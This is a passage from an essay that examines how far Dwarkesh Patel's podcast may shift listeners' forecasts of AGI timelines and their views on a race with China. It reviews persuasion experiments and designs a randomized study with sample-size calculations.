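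Patel's position has also changed more than once. In December 2025, between the essays arguing for longer and shorter timelines, he described himself as "moderately bearish in the short term, and explosively bullish in the long term". A regular listener who adopted his view would have lengthened her timeline in 2025 and shortened it sharply in late 2026.

Episode titles can also mislead. *AI 2027* later included a note saying that 2027 had been its single most likely year, while its median dates were somewhat later. A listener who already expected AGI in 2027 and listened carefully to Patel question Kokotajlo and Alexander could reasonably have moved her median to a later date.

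The show's effect on beliefs about China is even harder to predict from its content. Christiano warned that China could steal superintelligence if the labs built it without better security. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he concluded that the labs should stop improving their algorithms until they could protect their secrets. A listener who accepts the warning might instead conclude that America must race harder, perhaps with soldiers guarding the data centres, or that racing is pointless if the loser can steal the winner's work.

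Beliefs about timelines can also change beliefs about the race. Patel and Dean argued that long timelines favour China, so a listener who came to expect AGI in 2040 rather than 2028 after hearing Karpathy could become more worried about China. Short timelines needn't lead to support for a race. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence very soon, but Patel introduced his discussion with Erdil by saying the two agree that hostility to China is a mistake if the world will need a treaty.

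To test the direction of any effect, a researcher would need to know which episodes each listener heard and compare the listener's later beliefs with the views in those episodes. Counting episodes wouldn't be enough, because one interview with a trusted researcher might influence a listener more than ten others.

### The best case for influence

All three comparisons test for a sudden change, but the show might influence beliefs gradually. Regular listeners have heard researchers discuss intelligence explosions for years, often in more technical detail than a newspaper could print. This may have made them more willing to believe METR's report when it came out.

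Suppose one engineer gives a 1 per cent chance to superintelligence by 2030. Another has listened to Patel's guests since 2023 and gives it 20 per cent. Both then read a report that they consider four times as likely to appear in a world where superintelligence is coming by 2030 as in one where it isn't. The standard rule for updating a probability is

new odds = old odds × 4

The first engineer's odds rise from 1:99 to 4:99, or from 1 per cent to about 4 per cent. The second engineer's odds rise from 1:4 to 1:1, or from 20 per cent to 50 per cent. Someone using a before-and-after survey would attribute her entire 30-point rise to the METR report, though the report raised the estimate of a colleague who hadn't listened by only three points.

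This account explains why a podcast could matter even if no episode caused a visible jump. But it holds only if listening raised the second engineer's estimate. She may have started the podcast because she already took superintelligence seriously, or she may have learned to do so at work. Lambert recalled that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had been very anxious about the pace of progress a year before, and they had better sources of information than a podcast.

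Early exposure to the show probably mattered most for people who were not yet insiders. Aschenbrenner told Patel that he had discovered it when its best episode had "a couple of hundred views". He later wrote the most widely read essay on AGI of 2024, so even a tiny audience can include somebody important. But Patel said in the same conversation that Aschenbrenner was perhaps the most significant of three people who had taught him about AI, so we can't tell from Aschenbrenner's fondness for the show which of them shaped the other's timeline.

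Repetition by credible speakers should also make a forecast more persuasive. An engineer may dismiss one forecast of AGI by 2030 but find it harder to dismiss after hearing similar reasoning from several people who have trained large models. The effect would be weaker if she realized the speakers were friends who had formed their views together.

The show may also have given people a common vocabulary. Patel spent much of 2025 arguing that the missing ability in language models was "continual learning", the ability to keep learning on the job. If engineers and investors began using the term that way soon after his June essay, and repeated his examples, that would be good evidence that they had absorbed his account of the problem. Using the phrase alone wouldn't be good evidence, because AI researchers had used it for decades. People can also adopt his vocabulary to disagree with him, as several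 of his critics did.

Some of the ideas are older than the show. Mowshowitz observed that, apart from the timing, the world Christiano described in November 2026 was remarkably close to the one he might have described in 2016. Investors still disagree about Aschenbrenner's case, though most of them could have heard it at any time since 2024. The Economist's *Leopold Aschenbrenner's letter is wacky—and important* (2026) presents his latest letter as a sign of how far Silicon Valley and Wall Street still differ.

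### What experiments on persuasion have found

Experiments on other audiences give some idea of how large an effect to expect. The closest comparison to many hours of podcast listening is a television study that the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla ran in September 2020 and reported in *Consuming Cross-Cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*. They recruited 763 regular Fox News viewers and paid a random 40 per cent of them to watch up to seven hours of CNN a week for a month. At the end, the CNN group was about 5 percentage points more likely than the others to believe that people suffer from long Covid, and about 7 points more likely to support voting by mail. These effects had largely faded two months later, after most of the viewers had gone back to Fox.

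The study shows that long exposure can change the views of even committed partisans. It probably overstates how much Patel could change experts' views, because CNN was covering stories that Fox viewers had hardly heard, while a lab researcher has already heard most arguments about AGI. It may fit congressional aides better. But Patel's listeners return by choice for years, so any effect on them has less chance to fade.

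The best evidence on how much experts change their minds comes from the Forecasting Research Institute. In 2023 it paid 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical, to spend eight weeks discussing whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that the worried group's median estimate of the probability fell from 25 to 20 per cent, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1 to 0.12 per cent. If weeks of argument with informed opponents change people's estimates so little, a two-hour interview seems unlikely to change them much more.

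That comparison has limits. The institute chose participants because they disagreed strongly, and it used no control group. Participants were also forecasting a catastrophe many decades away, at a time when AI models were far weaker than those of 2026. An engineer who gives AGI by 2030 a 40 per cent chance could plausibly change that estimate by many more percentage points than a sceptic who starts at 0.1 per cent.

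In another old study, *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (2022), Vael Gates and Collin Burns showed introductory texts and talks on AI safety to 28 people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. The participants preferred technical material by other machine-learning researchers to more philosophical writing. That favours Patel's format, in which researchers explain their reasoning at length. But the participants rated the material, and people can like an argument without changing their forecasts. Gates and Burns also ran the study around the time of ChatGPT's release, when many researchers were new to these ideas.

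People interested in the effects of AI safety videos have proposed testing them at watch parties, where an organizer would question guests before and after a screening. This would be cheap and could quickly show whether a video has any immediate effect. But after a film about the dangers of AI, guests can guess which answer the host hopes for, and people who accept such an invitation are already interested in the subject. The organizer could reduce both problems by showing half the guests an unrelated film in another room and questioning everyone again a month later. A screening of Patel's show would also have to last an entire evening.

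### A study that could settle the question

A better study would recruit a panel of technical staff at frontier labs and a panel of legislative aides who work on technology. Each member would estimate the probability that a superhuman AI researcher, as the AI Futures Project defines it, will exist by the end of 2030. Members would also say whether they think one country must win a race for advanced AI and whether the United States should seek a treaty with China.

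She would then randomly assign each person an interview that argues for short timelines, one that argues for long timelines, or one about history. If the show merely makes AI seem more urgent, both AI interviews should shorten listeners' timelines. If listeners follow the arguments, the first should shorten their timelines and the second should lengthen them.

Many lab staff will already have heard the famous episodes, so the study should use new interviews. Patel could lend the researcher recordings before he released them, which would also stop people in the history group from hearing them. He would have to delay each release by about a month, which he might not want to do when a guest has news. Someone other than Patel or his sponsors should pay for the study and publish the result whatever it is.

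The number of people needed in each group is

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² × (1 − ρ²) ÷ δ²

Here δ is the smallest shift worth detecting, σ is how widely people's answers vary, and ρ is how closely a person's second answer follows her first. The figures 1.96 and 0.84 give the usual 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of finding a real effect. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points and ρ is 0.8, detecting a shift of 5 points takes

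2 × 7.84 × 625 × 0.36 ÷ 25 ≈ 142

people in each group. Without the first round of questions it would take 392, so asking everyone beforehand saves a great deal of recruiting.

A real panel would have to be larger than this. If only 70 per cent of people listen to the interview they receive, and the rest don't change their beliefs, the average shift falls from 5 points to 3.5, which roughly doubles the number of participants needed. If one person in five also ignores the second questionnaire, the researcher has to recruit even more.

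| Shift among those who listen | People per group if everyone listens and replies | People per group with 70% listening and 80% replying |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 36 | 90 |
| 5 points | 142 | 360 |
| 2 points | 882 | 2,250 |

Colleagues also talk to each other, so the researcher should assign whole teams to an interview rather than individuals. With teams of five whose members think somewhat alike (a correlation of 0.1), the number of people needed per group rises by 40 per cent, from 360 to 504. Three groups would then need about 1,500 people from the labs and the same number of aides. If the labs employ 6,000 technical staff, that is a quarter of them, which few companies would allow. Dropping the long-timeline interview would reduce the number to about 1,000 but remove the test of direction. A shift of only 2 points among lab staff would be practically impossible to detect.

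The panel would be most valuable if something like METR's report appeared halfway through. Both groups would read the same news, so it wouldn't spoil the comparison as it did in November 2026. The researcher could also see whether the news changed the views of people who had heard the short-timeline interview more than those of people who had heard about history, as we would expect if the strongest argument for the show's influence is right.
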